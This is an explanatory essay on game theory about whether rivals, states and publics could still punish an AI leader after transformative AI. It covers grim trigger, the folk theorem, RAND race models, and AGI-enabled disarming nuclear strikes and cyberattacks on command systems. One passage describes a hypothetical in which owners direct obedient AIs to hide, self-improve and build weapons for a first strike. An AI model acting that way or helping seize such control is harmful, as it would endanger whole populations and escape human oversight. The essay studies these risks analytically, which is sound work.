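# Whether Rivals, States and Publics Could Still Punish an AI Leader After Transformative AI

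## Repeated dealings, reputation and the final period

In game theory, a final period is a round of dealings after which nobody can reward or punish what the players did in it. People who expect to deal with each other again have a selfish reason to keep their word, since the other side can punish them later for breaking it. That reason is gone in a final period, and anyone who still keeps a promise does so out of conscience or habit.

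The idea has entered the debate about artificial intelligence because of the people who run the leading companies, including Sam Altman at OpenAI, Dario Amodei at Anthropic, Demis Hassabis at Google DeepMind and Mark Zuckerberg at Meta. Their companies have made voluntary promises about a technology that several of these leaders call dangerous. OpenAI's 2018 charter committed it to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI able to do most human cognitive work) before it did. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including these four, promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds set in advance. Competition works against these promises, sometimes within a single company. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*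 (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND report, mentions both Hassabis's public warning that society may not be ready for AGI and Google co-founder Sergey Brin's demand that the company's AI team work 60-hour weeks to win the race.

Some people fear that such promises would no longer bind a leader once transformative AI arrived, which is when they would matter most. Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and the balance of power at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton 2020) uses a similar definition, taken from the analyst Holden Karnofsky. A leader who developed such AI first might never again need the goodwill of the people who had relied on the promises. Others reply that this holds only if one actor gains near-total control, meaning that no other actor can impose a serious loss on it. Otherwise,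 they argue, rival companies, states and publics could still punish the leader. Both sides rely on a few results about repeated games.

### One round

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard model of a promise that each side would like the other to keep. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied it at RAND in 1950, and Albert Tucker supplied the story of the two prisoners. In an AI version, two companies have each promised to hold back a new model until it has passed safety tests. Each must decide, without knowing what the other will do, whether to keep the promise (cooperate) or release early (defect). Defection here means breaking a commitment or norm for one's own gain, from dropping a safety pledge to trying to seize power. In each cell, the first number is company A's payoff and the second is company B's.

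| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four payoffs are conventionally labeled T (temptation) for defecting against a cooperator, worth 5; R (reward) for joint cooperation, worth 3; P (punishment) for joint defection, worth 1; and S (the sucker's payoff) for cooperating alone, worth 0. The political scientist Robert Axelrod made these values common in the 1980s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). Any numbers in the order T > R > P > S give the same dilemma.

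If B cooperates, A gets 3 for cooperating and 5 for defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. A does better by defecting either way, and so does B, so two self-interested companies end up with 1 each when they could have had 3 each. Talking beforehand doesn't help, because it doesn't change the payoffs.

Not every race to build AI necessarily has these payoffs. If a company feared the consequences of its own early release so much that T fell below R, the game would become a stag hunt, in which each side does best to cooperate if the other does, and only mistrust prevents cooperation. The threat of later punishment matters when T is larger than R, as it probably is for someone tempted by a large lead over everyone else.

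### Many rounds, and no known end

Suppose the two companies face the same choice repeatedly, without knowing which round will be the last. Each can then base its choice on what the other has done. The harshest simple rule, called grim trigger, is to cooperate until the other side defects once, then defect in every later round. John Nash described this rule in written comments on a draft of Flood's report.

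Whether the threat works depends on how much later rounds weigh against the present one. The discount factor, written δ and lying between 0 and 1, measures this: a payoff in the next round counts for δ times the same payoff now, one in the round after that for δ², and so on. Suppose B follows grim trigger. If A cooperates in every round, it collects

R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ).

If A defects, it collects T at once. From the next round on B defects, A's best answer is to defect as well, and A gets P each time, for a total of

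T + δP/(1 − δ).

Cooperation pays at least as well when R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ). Multiplying through by (1 − δ) gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, and collecting the terms in δ gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the payoffs above, this is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5. A defector gains 2 today and loses 2 in every later round. At δ = 0.5, all the later rounds together weigh as much as today (0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 and so on adds up to 1), so the gain and the losses cancel out. At δ = 0.6, cooperation is worth 7.5 and defection 6.5. At δ = 0.4, cooperation is worth 5 and defection about 5.7. Waiting to defect doesn't change this comparison, because the game is the same at the start of every round. The threat is believable because once each company expects the other to defect, defecting is its own best choice.

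The discount factor is a person's patience, meaning how much they care about next year, multiplied by the chance that the dealings will continue into next year, which theorists sometimes call the shadow of the future. A leader who values next year's payoffs at 90 per cent of this year's, and sees a 95 per cent chance that the dealings will go on, has a discount factor of 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86, which is comfortably enough to sustain cooperation. If the same leader, no greedier or less patient than before, comes to think there is an even chance that the dealings will end within the year, the figure drops to 0.45 and defection becomes the better choice.

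A small change in the discount factor near the threshold can determine whether cooperation is possible. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) gives an example of a prisoner's dilemma in which defection in every round is the only equilibrium if the players' discount factor is below 0.5. An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone. At exactly 0.5, steady cooperation becomes possible.

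Even where repeated dealings make cooperation possible, people may not cooperate. In *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) pooled 15 experimental papers in which 2,415 people made 157,170 choices, most of them in games where the experimenter announced the odds of another round. They estimated how often people would cooperate in the opening round, with payoffs somewhat more favourable to cooperation than those above. Among players in their fifteenth repeated game, the estimate rises from about 20 per cent when the chance of continuing is roughly one in ten to about 81 per cent when it is roughly nine in ten. Among players in their first game, it rises only from 49 to 62 per cent. So people do respond to the prospect of further dealings, though largely after practice. The heads of AI companies have plenty of practice with repeated dealings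 in ordinary business, but none has lived through a transition to transformative AI, and nobody will tell them the odds of further dealings.

### A known last round

Suppose instead that both companies know there will be exactly ten rounds. In the tenth, no later round remains in which to punish anyone, so the game is the one-off dilemma again and both defect. In the ninth, each knows that the other will defect in the tenth whatever happens now, so both defect again. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, and each company ends with 10 points instead of 30. Theorists call this backward induction. It shows that a known final round can prevent cooperation in the rounds before it as well.

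Cooperation can unravel even without a fixed end date. If the players know in advance how the chance of further dealings will shrink, they can work out the stage at which it becomes too small for the fear of punishment to outweigh the gain from defecting, and the unravelling starts there. The philosophers Becker and Cudd made this point, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses it against the whole argument. Each player would have to be able to identify that stage, believe that the other had identified it too, believe that the other believed this, and so on. People don't reason like that, and in long games of fixed length they mostly cooperate until the last few rounds.

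Two players can have good reason to cooperate even when they know their dealings will end. If A thinks there is a small chance that B will simply return cooperation for cooperation, A does well to cooperate for a long time, and a purely calculating B does well to let A keep thinking so. David Kreps and colleagues showed in 1982 that this can keep both players cooperating until close to the end.

The claim that a coming final period must already undermine every promise AI leaders make today is weak, because it requires shared, exact knowledge of the future that nobody has. The claim about the final period itself is much harder to refute. So is the claim that a leader who privately concludes the end is close has a reason to defect, even if nobody else has noticed. Backward induction needs common knowledge, but the drop from 0.86 to 0.45 happened in one person's mind.

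### The folk theorem and the minmax payoff

Cooperation sustained by grim trigger in a two-player game is a special case of a broader result, called the folk theorem because game theorists knew it before anyone published it. Fudenberg and Maskin proved a strong version for players who discount the future. It covers any outcome that the players could reach by some pattern of play and that gives each of them more, on average, than the worst the others could force on them. If the game has no known end and the players are patient enough, there are strategies that produce this outcome and that no player gains by abandoning at any point. With three or more players, the proof also needs payoffs that can vary independently enough for the group to reward those who carried out a punishment. Cooperation is only one of many outcomes that can be sustained this way, so the theorem shows what is possible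 among patient players but doesn't predict what they will do.

For AI leaders, the theorem's condition on patience matters less than its condition on the minmax payoff, which is the lowest payoff the other players can force on a player who responds as well as possible. In the game above, A's minmax payoff is 1. The harshest thing B can do is defect, and A can always defect in return and get 1, so B cannot push A down to 0.

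Steady cooperation gives 3, and the gap between 3 and 1 deters the players from defecting. If a defector receives the minmax payoff m in every round after the defection, the earlier derivation holds with m in place of P, and the condition becomes δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − m). The results below use T = 5 and R = 3 and show how much depends on the gap.

| Lowest payoff the others can force on a defector (m) | Discount factor needed for cooperation |
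|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.67 |
| 2.5 | 0.8 |
| 3 or more | none below 1 is enough |

In the last row, the threat of punishment can't deter the leader from defecting, even if the dealings continue forever and the leader is perfectly patient. The others are still present and angry, but the worst they can do leaves the leader no worse off than if it had cooperated.

The folk theorem also assumes that the players face the same game in every round, but a large enough defection changes the game. A company that releases an untested model remains about as exposed to courts, customers and governments as it was. In a power grab, however, a small group tries to take illegitimate control of a company, a state or the world. If it succeeded, it could raise its own m, because it would have seized some of the means by which others might have punished it. The table also assumes that the others carry out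 the punishment, which they will do only if it is in their interest.

### Reputation, and why transformative AI might be the last round

In the two-company game, the injured party does the punishing. An AI leader deals with far more people, and most of those who could punish a broken promise would not be its direct victims. They include engineers who choose where to work, investors, customers, ministers, voters and the heads of rival companies. A leader's reputation is what these people expect of the leader, based on what they have seen or heard of its past conduct, and it restrains the leader when they act on that expectation. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022) surveys models of cooperation in large populations and finds that its extent depends on who interacts with whom, what they know, and which rewards and punishments are feasible. A defection therefore brings no reputational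 punishment if it stays secret, or if the people who hear of it have nothing left to withhold.

Reputational restraint is good conduct that rests on the expectation of later reward or punishment. While it operates, a calculating leader and an honest one behave alike, for example by publishing safety tests and delaying risky releases. Years of kept promises are therefore good evidence that keeping promises has benefited the leader so far, but rather poor evidence of what the leader would do once that changed. Outsiders could tell the two kinds of leader apart only in a final period, when it would be too late to use the knowledge.

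Transformative AI might bring about such a period in two ways, which correspond to δ and m in the formula. First, the dealings might stop. If AI systems did the work of a company's staff, its head would have less to fear from resignations, and if the company could supply most of its own needs, it would have less reason to care whether customers or investors came back. Abraham and colleagues include an ending of this kind in their model of a race between two countries, which is over once either develops AGI. Second, the dealings might continue, but the leader might gain technical or military means that no court or government could overcome. A leader can also defect because it is mistaken about either δ or m. Its decision depends on what it believes about them at the time, and the sanctions (the losses that others impose afterwards, whether legal, commercial, political or military) come too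 late to correct that belief.

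## The argument that a final period requires near-total control

Most formal models of the AI race stop when somebody wins, so they treat transformative AI as a final period. Abraham and colleagues write that once a country develops AGI, "the game ends". Those who think the winner could still be punished object that this ending is a modelling choice, and that real dealings with the winner would continue unless it had gained near-total control.

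### Models that stop at the finish line

The RAND model has two countries as players, with the United States and China as the main example, and assumes that companies follow their country's lead. Each country chooses between a baseline pace of development and an accelerated pace that puts less effort into reducing risk. Exactly one country develops AGI and receives a payoff of A. The other receives B, because some of the benefit spreads. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the other comes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either country accelerates, both also lose c, which represents the harm from accidents, misuse, war between great powers and AI that nobody controls.

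Suppose the countries choose once. A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − x, so it gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c. If the gain is larger than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate. If c is larger, the game is a stag hunt, and a country would accelerate only if it did not trust the other to hold back.

In the repeated version, AGI fails to arrive in any given round with probability p. The countries then collect interim returns from ordinary AI progress: C each if both hold back, D each if both accelerate, and F for a country that accelerates alone. If each country has to pick one pace and keep it until AGI arrives, joint restraint is stable when

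((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F.

The left side is the net gain from racing, weighted by how soon AGI is likely to come. The right side is what a country gives up in the meantime by accelerating alone. If a country also does better in the meantime by accelerating, the right side is negative, and restraint is stable only if c is larger than the gain from racing.

Abraham and colleagues then let the countries play grim trigger. With the terms common to both sides cancelled, restraint is stable when

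c + (p/(1 − p))(C − D) > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B) + p(F − D).

The left side is what the defector stands to lose by breaking the agreement. The defector brings on the shared risk c and loses the difference between joint restraint and joint acceleration in each of the p/(1 − p) rounds it can expect before AGI. The right side is the value of a one-round head start, in which AGI may arrive with the odds tilted towards the defector.

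As an invented example, let A = 10, B = 2, x = 0.25, c = 1, C = 1, D = 0 and F = 2. The right side is then always 2, and restraint is stable if p is above 0.5, meaning that AGI has less than an even chance of arriving in any one round. If A rises to 42, the gap between winning and losing grows fivefold, and p has to be above 0.75.

In this model, the other country punishes a defector by switching to acceleration, which hurts the defector only in the rounds before AGI. Afterwards the winner keeps A, which is the same size whether it kept the agreement or broke it. A country that defects in the round when AGI arrives bears only c, which falls on both countries anyway. As p approaches zero, the grim-trigger condition reduces to c > (0.5 − x)(A − B), the condition for the game played once. Repeated play therefore deters defection less as AGI gets closer, even before the game has formally ended.

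Other models end in the same way. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the game ends when one player deploys AGI, and the follower is expected to keep a market share close to zero. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which studies how people and language models play such races, two companies choose each round between a safe step and a faster, unsafe one. After the fifth round and each later one, there is a 20 per cent chance that the race stops and the company furthest ahead receives the prize. Each unsafe choice raises the chance that a company loses all it has earned, but this penalty is random and the rival can't impose it.

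Repeated dealings may also make rivalry worse. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, starts with a single-round game between the United States and China. Mutual cooperation would give the highest economic growth, yet the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Root then adds the prospect of "wonder weapons" from AGI breakthroughs, repeated rounds and pre-emptive strikes, and each addition strengthens the incentive to compete. Cooperation on limiting the spread of AGI becomes possible once the model includes dangers that build up for both sides, such as misuse and misaligned AI.

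Economists who study conflict have found the same thing in other settings, though it seems to contradict the usual lesson about the shadow of the future. Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996), in *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?*, modelled a conflict that unfolds over time and found more waste when the parties valued the future more, when their resources could grow faster and when fighting was more effective. Transformative AI could plausibly raise at least the last two. *Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future* (2009) explains a similar result by how a fight changes the parties' later strength. If winning today makes a party stronger in every later round, a longer future makes winning today more valuable. In a laboratory test, people chose risky conflict more often as the future became more important.

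*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, a post on the LessWrong forum, reaches a similar conclusion without mathematics. It assumes that engineers learn to build AIs that reliably follow orders and that several groups come to own one. Any owner could tell its AI to hide, improve itself, build factories and devise weapons, and then strike before another owner did the same. The first to strike would probably win, so the owners face a one-time prisoner's dilemma, with more players joining as the technology spreads.

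An owner whose AI could run factories that built more factories would depend as little on suppliers as on staff or customers, and would have little to fear from losing anyone's trust. *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) contrasts AI with global problems such as overfishing and pollution, where countries keep dealing with one another for decades and everyone can see the damage. A lead in AI compounds and is hard for outsiders to see, and a rival that falls behind has no equivalent of the nuclear second strike, the ability to absorb an attack and still retaliate.

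### The reply in four premises

The reply, that transformative AI need not be a final period, has four premises:

1. Later punishment deters a leader as long as someone can impose it.
2. Only near-total control removes everyone who can.
3. Near-total control is unlikely.
4. Those who remain would punish a defector.

If all this is right, reputational restraint survives transformative AI.

The claim that only near-total control removes everyone who can punish follows almost directly from the definition of near-total control. That definition has to count coalitions as actors, because forty middling countries might each be too weak to hurt the leader but able to do so together. Because the claim is nearly true by definition, it contains little information about the world and doesn't settle how large a technical or military lead would put someone beyond punishment. A leader could also escape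 punishment while others are still able to punish, for example by hiding the defection or by having a government's protection.

How likely near-total control is depends on the period considered, as well as on how evenly companies and countries are matched, which is an empirical question. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* says the world might survive with a handful of superintelligent AIs under a few governments, but not indefinitely, because the temptation to strike first would remain. A one per cent chance each year that somebody gains near-total control would add up to about 40 per cent over fifty years. If a leader is to fear punishment for more than a few years, the argument therefore has to show that near-total control is unlikely within the working life of today's leaders, not just when AGI arrives.

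The claim that those who remain would be willing to punish is also empirical. A government might be able to prosecute the head of a leading AI company but choose not to because it wants the company's taxes and technology.

The remaining claim, that later punishment deters as long as someone can impose it, is false as stated. Punishment deters if the expected loss outweighs the expected gain, and the ability to punish doesn't guarantee that the loss will be large or likely. A leader who faced certain but trivial fines would still have reason to defect. The premise therefore has to specify how large and how likely the punishment would be. Even then, the low chance of near-total control doesn't establish the reply's conclusion that the leader will be restrained, because a leader deciding whether to defect also considers how much that control would be worth.

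### Adding the dealings after AGI

The RAND model can't settle any of this, because it leaves out everything the countries might do to each other after AGI. A and B are each a single sum meant to cover the present value of all later benefits. In principle, A could already include losses from sanctions. But then A should be smaller for a winner who broke an agreement than for one who kept it, and in the model it isn't.

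B is above zero, which suggests that the game would continue after one country wins. The losing country still exists and still benefits from AGI, and in some cases it could benefit more than the winner. Abraham and colleagues mention this second-mover advantage among the extensions to their work. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a model of the race to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), likewise ends when one player succeeds, but it lists among its limitations that the loser might keep trying to build its own superintelligence. RAND defines AGI as a discontinuous change from existing AI, so a single round can decide the outcome. If capabilities instead improved step by step and spread between steps, it would be hard to say in which round the game had ended.

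Suppose that after AGI, the loser of the race can impose an expected loss s on a winner who accelerated while the other held back. This extension and its numbers are an illustration and not part of the RAND model. With the earlier values, in a single round, a country that holds back alongside its rival expects 6 and one that accelerates alone expects 7. The lone accelerator wins three times out of four, so its expected punishment is 0.75s. Any s above about 1.3 therefore makes restraint the better choice, and that is small compared with the prize of 10. The reply is most convincing here, because a modest threat of punishment after AGI can deter acceleration in a single round, which no threat before AGI could do. The threat doesn't guarantee restraint, because if each country expects the other to accelerate, both still will.

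If A is 42, accelerating alone is worth 31, joint restraint is worth 22, and the punishment s must exceed 12. A country whose own share of the benefits is worth 2 would then have to inflict a loss of more than 12 on the richest and strongest country in the world.

### When the threat outweighs the prize

The same reasoning applies to a person who runs an AI company, with the chance of near-total control added. The following model is again only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Set the payoff of restraint at zero. A leader who defects has a chance w of gaining near-total control, which is worth V. With the remaining chance, 1 − w, the leader gains only g, the ordinary profit from breaking a promise, and the others impose a later loss L with probability r. The expected payoff of defection is

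wV + (1 − w)(g − rL).

Restraint holds when this is below zero, which happens when

rL > g + Vw/(1 − w).

Without the last term, this is ordinary deterrence, in which the expected loss has to exceed the ordinary gain. The last term adds the probability of near-total control multiplied by its value.

If g = 1, L = 10 and r = 0.5, a defector who fails to gain control gains 1 and loses 5 on average. The leader is then restrained only while w is below about 3.8 per cent if V is 100, or about 16.7 per cent if V is 20. The table gives the highest w at which the leader is restrained for other values of V and r.

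| Value of near-total control (V) | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.8% | 16.7% | 31.0% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 3.8% | 8.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.9% |

Later punishment can therefore fail to deter even when a shared outcome, in which several actors keep enough power to impose serious losses on one another, is very likely. Suppose that w is 5 per cent and V is 100, with the other numbers as before. The defector has a 95 per cent chance of still facing rivals, courts and governments, and in that case they punish half of the time. The expected payoff of defecting is still positive, at 5 − 3.8 = 1.2. On an ordinary reading of "unlikely" and "would punish", all four premises could be true in this example and the conclusion false.

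A defector who fails can lose a company, a fortune, freedom and at worst life, but no more than that, while the prize for success may have no limit. In the last column of the table, even punishment that is certain doesn't deter a leader who values control at 1,000 and puts the chance of getting it at 1 per cent. Harsher sanctions help only until they take everything the leader has.

This matters little for most broken promises. If a company drops a safety pledge or releases a model early, its chance of gaining near-total control from that act alone is close to zero, and the condition reduces to rL > g. With L = 10 and r = 0.5, punishment deters any defection worth less than 5. The reply is much stronger for ordinary defections than for a power grab, where the defector is trying to raise w. Some acts look ordinary but still shift the odds of the race. Cutting safety tests to save three months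 gains little by itself, but if it raised the chance of control by even one percentage point, that would be worth 10 to a leader with V at 1,000.

Setting the payoff of restraint at zero also makes the reply look stronger than it is, or at least simplifies it, because a leader who holds back may lose out to somebody who doesn't. Suppose w is only 2 per cent and V is 100, so that defecting has an expected payoff of about −1.9 and restraint should hold. Now suppose that holding back also carries a 10 per cent chance that a rival gains near-total control, an outcome worth −20 to the leader, and that defecting would remove this danger. Restraint is then worth −2, and defecting is slightly better. The leader now defects out of fear of what others will do rather than ambition, although the threat of punishment is the same as before. On the other hand, a leader far enough ahead might have a fair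 chance of control without breaking any promise, and would have less reason to risk sanctions.

A more patient leader is not necessarily easier to deter either, which fits what Skaperdas and Syropoulos found. Patience makes a player easier to deter in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but here its effect depends on how long the prize and the punishment last. Suppose sanctions would last five years and near-total control would last indefinitely. For a leader who values each year at 90 per cent of the one before, the sanctions weigh as much as 4.1 years at full value and the control as much as 10. At 99 per cent, the figures are 4.9 and 100. The more patient leader therefore gives slightly more weight to the punishment and ten times as much to the prize.

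### Whether anything limits the prize

The objection depends on V being large compared with L, and there are reasons to doubt that it is. One is that the leader might not control the AI. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* multiplies the winner's prize by the probability that the AGI does what its makers intend, and subtracts the cost of a catastrophe weighted by the probability that it doesn't. If V is 100, the probability that the AGI does what its makers intend is 0.9 and a catastrophe would cost the leader 500, the prize is worth 90 − 50 = 40, and the highest w at which restraint holds rises from 3.8 to 9.1 per cent. *Why AGI is not like climate change* argues that racing lowers the chance of solving the control problem, and so lowers the value of winning. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that the upside of racing may be overestimated,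 and that racing isn't in a country's own interest once its dangers are counted.

This is a good reason for caution, but it has little to do with reputation. A leader who fears losing control of the AI would hold back even if nobody could punish them, and that fear would fade if engineers found a reliable way to make AIs obey. The reply needs a limit on V that holds even if the AI works perfectly.

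Diminishing returns might provide one. The second billion dollars changes a life much less than the first. Suppose that a leader cares mainly about money and values each doubling of wealth equally, a common assumption in economics. If near-total control multiplied the leader's fortune by a thousand, that would be about ten doublings. A sanction that took 99.9 per cent of the fortune would be about ten halvings, so V and L would be equal. If the others punished half the time, and the ordinary gain were negligible, defecting would be worthwhile only if the chance of control were above one in three.

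Abundance strengthens the point. V measures how much better control is than a shared outcome, and if transformative AI made everyone rich, the shared outcome would already offer nearly everything money can buy, perhaps including a longer life. A defector would have less to gain by taking over and more to lose by being excluded, provided the others could still withhold the benefits.

The argument from diminishing returns is less persuasive for what near-total control gives beyond wealth. One benefit is safety from everyone else. Its value depends on how much the leader fears the others, and could be very high for someone who expected a hostile state or a despised rival to take control instead, though it stops growing once the leader is completely safe. Another is the power to decide how the world will be run. If a leader wants the future to follow a particular religion, ideology or moral view,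 there is no obvious point at which more of this power stops mattering. A leader who thinks that billions of future lives depend on the outcome may value control far above anything a court could take away, so the leader who is hardest to deter could be one who sincerely means well.

The people in these positions are also not a random sample. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* assumes that those in charge of AGI projects like power and prefer their own values to the average of humanity's. Most people would probably refuse a small chance of ruling the world if failure meant prison, but the inequality has to hold for everyone in a position to try, including the person with the highest V and the most optimistic estimate of w.

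## What it would take to be beyond punishment by force

Under near-total control, no other actor or coalition can impose a serious loss on the leader, such as a prison sentence, a lost market or a destroyed city. Wealth and technology contribute to this control only as far as they remove others' ability to harm the leader. The control must also last as long as the leader cares about the outcome.

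Several lesser positions can be mistaken for being beyond punishment by force. One is a technological lead. In a 2026 interview with the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace pointed out that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and that American conventional forces are far stronger. Yet the United States can't force Russia to give way on matters Russia cares about enough. A monopoly on one technology leaves others free to use older weapons. The ruler of a single state can silence its courts but not foreign ones. An advantage can also be temporary. For part of the Cold War, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines because they were noisy and had to pass through narrow stretches of sea to reach the open ocean. Even then, it could never have sunk them all at once.

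Decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term, is closer to near-total control. *AGI and World Government* (2026), from the research group Forethought, defines it as technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". According to Forethought, a project with this advantage might automate nearly the whole economy, raise an army quickly, disarm every other military without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building a rival system. But having the ability to take control is different from having control, since an actor could decline to use the ability and lose it when others caught up. An actor could also be safe from punishment with no prospect of ruling the world.

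Govind Pimpale, a fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, uses a narrower test that is easier to apply. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, he writes that a state would have a decisive strategic advantage if it could disable every other state's nuclear arsenal at once without suffering unacceptable damage in return. As long as no state can do this, several states can still destroy an opponent's cities, and none has near-total control. Even a state that could do it might struggle to rule the others. As Winter-Levy noted, the United States had overwhelming technical superiority in Vietnam and over the Taliban, and lost both wars.

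### Fearon's case that deterrence survives

The political scientist James Fearon doubts that AI will let any state disarm a well-prepared nuclear rival. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he explains that nuclear weapons changed war because a state can use them against an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. To undo that change, AGI would have to let its owner destroy the enemy's weapons before launch or stop nearly all of them afterwards.

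A disarming first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, truck-mounted launchers, aircraft and buried stockpiles at almost the same moment. Thousands of sensors, missiles, and people or machines would all have to work as intended, and nobody could test the whole operation beforehand. Fearon therefore doubts that even a very capable AI could reliably estimate the chance of success, since there are no similar events to check the estimate against. The defender can also add decoys, or choose between plans with a private coin toss, which an AI can't predict without detailed information about the toss.

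A strike that depends on thousands of steps can easily fail even if each step is very reliable. In an invented example with 1,000 independent steps, each 99.9 per cent reliable, everything would work only about 37 per cent of the time. At 99.99 per cent per step, everything would work about 90 per cent of the time, which still leaves a one-in-ten chance of nuclear retaliation. A real plan would include backups, so a single failure wouldn't ruin it. But the attacker couldn't test the backups under real conditions either, and some failures would affect many parts at once.

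Fearon argues that a state can get around its enemy's missile defences. Hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably. A state could also release underwater drones near a port, or smuggle small nuclear devices into the enemy's country in advance, as traffickers smuggle drugs. Russia has already developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo designed for long range, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences.

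He also compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the result, and conflict between nuclear states to an auction. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war or by using a few nuclear weapons, and a side that has lost every battle can still bid. How much each side cares about the dispute therefore matters at least as much as its strength. A lead in AI might give a state better drones and factories, but it wouldn't make the state more willing to lose its cities over another country's territory.

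Nuclear deterrence protects only what a state would plausibly risk nuclear war to keep. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, observe that American nuclear weapons didn't stop Russia from invading Ukraine. They argue that if deterrence holds, the winner of the AGI race would not rule the world, but it could win proxy wars in places its nuclear rivals wouldn't risk their cities to defend.

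Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, took the opposite view in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects better sensors to find even the quietest submarines, millions or billions of mouse-sized drones to sabotage nuclear forces, and robot factories to build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. He argues that a lead of a couple of years would bring "complete dominance", and that a few months might be enough. His main historical example is the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years defeated Iraq in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 troops and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 troops and more than 3,000 tanks. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, however, so the war shows what such a lead can do to an army but is weak evidence about deterrence.

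### Attacks on the chain of command

A superintelligent system might disrupt the other side's warning and command systems instead of destroying its weapons. If a government couldn't tell that an attack was under way, or couldn't reach its crews, it might never launch its surviving missiles. Winter-Levy called cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to weaken nuclear command systems, and the hardest to assess. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) doubts that anyone could hack a launch system outright, but expects attackers to use software flaws found by AI to confuse or delay the systems that warn of an attack. Missiles fired on low trajectories from submarines 2,000 kilometres away could then arrive in ten minutes.

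Fearon recommends cutting command systems off from outside networks much more strictly. Some states also have arrangements for retaliating even if their command systems fail completely. In the same interview as Winter-Levy, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, described the "letter of last resort" on British submarines. The commander opens it after judging that an attack has destroyed the country, and it may contain the prime minister's instruction to retaliate. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to retaliate automatically if its leadership was destroyed.

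The effects of an attack on communications would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons before the other side recovered. The forum post *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* estimates that killing a country's leaders and cutting its communications would suppress its decision-making for minutes or hours. Even that delay could help the attacker, who would no longer need to hit everything at once.

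States could respond by making retaliation more automatic. Goldstein and Salib suggest that a frightened government might let more people order a launch, or build a system that fires unless someone cancels the launch at regular intervals. Either would make the country harder to disarm, but would also make an accidental nuclear war more likely.

### Missile defence and its price

A missile shield would not have to be perfect if a first strike had already destroyed most of the missiles. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* puts China's arsenal at about 600 warheads. The table shows how many of 600 would land if an attacker destroyed some share before launch and intercepted some share of the rest. The shares are invented, and the calculation assumes that each warhead's fate is independent of the others'.

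| Destroyed before launch | Intercepted after launch | Warheads that land, on average | Chance that at least one lands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | none | 60 | nearly 100% |
| 99% | none | 6 | 99.8% |
| 99% | 90% | 0.6 | 45% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 0.06 | 6% |

Neither a disarming strike nor missile defense would be enough alone, but together they might reduce the risk of retaliation to a level that a reckless leader would accept. Assuming that each warhead's survival is independent of the others' makes the attacker's task look easier than it is, because warheads travel in groups. According to Winter-Levy, a single submarine can carry as many as 200, so missing one submarine could mean failing completely. Strategists also disagree about how much damage is enough to deter. Many academics think a few surviving warheads would be enough, while American policy has long rested on the assumption that losing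 two cities is very different from losing twenty.

Pimpale's argument is strongest on the cost of such a shield. The cost-exchange ratio compares the cost of adding a missile with the cost of stopping it. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, so adding missiles is cheaper than stopping them. If AI did most of the design and paperwork for one side only, he writes, that side's interceptors might cost $100,000, and stopping a missile would then be cheaper than adding one. Radar and laser satellites, along with underwater drones, could also find submarines and mobile launchers. He expects AI to make a disarming strike a realistic possibility by the mid-2030s.

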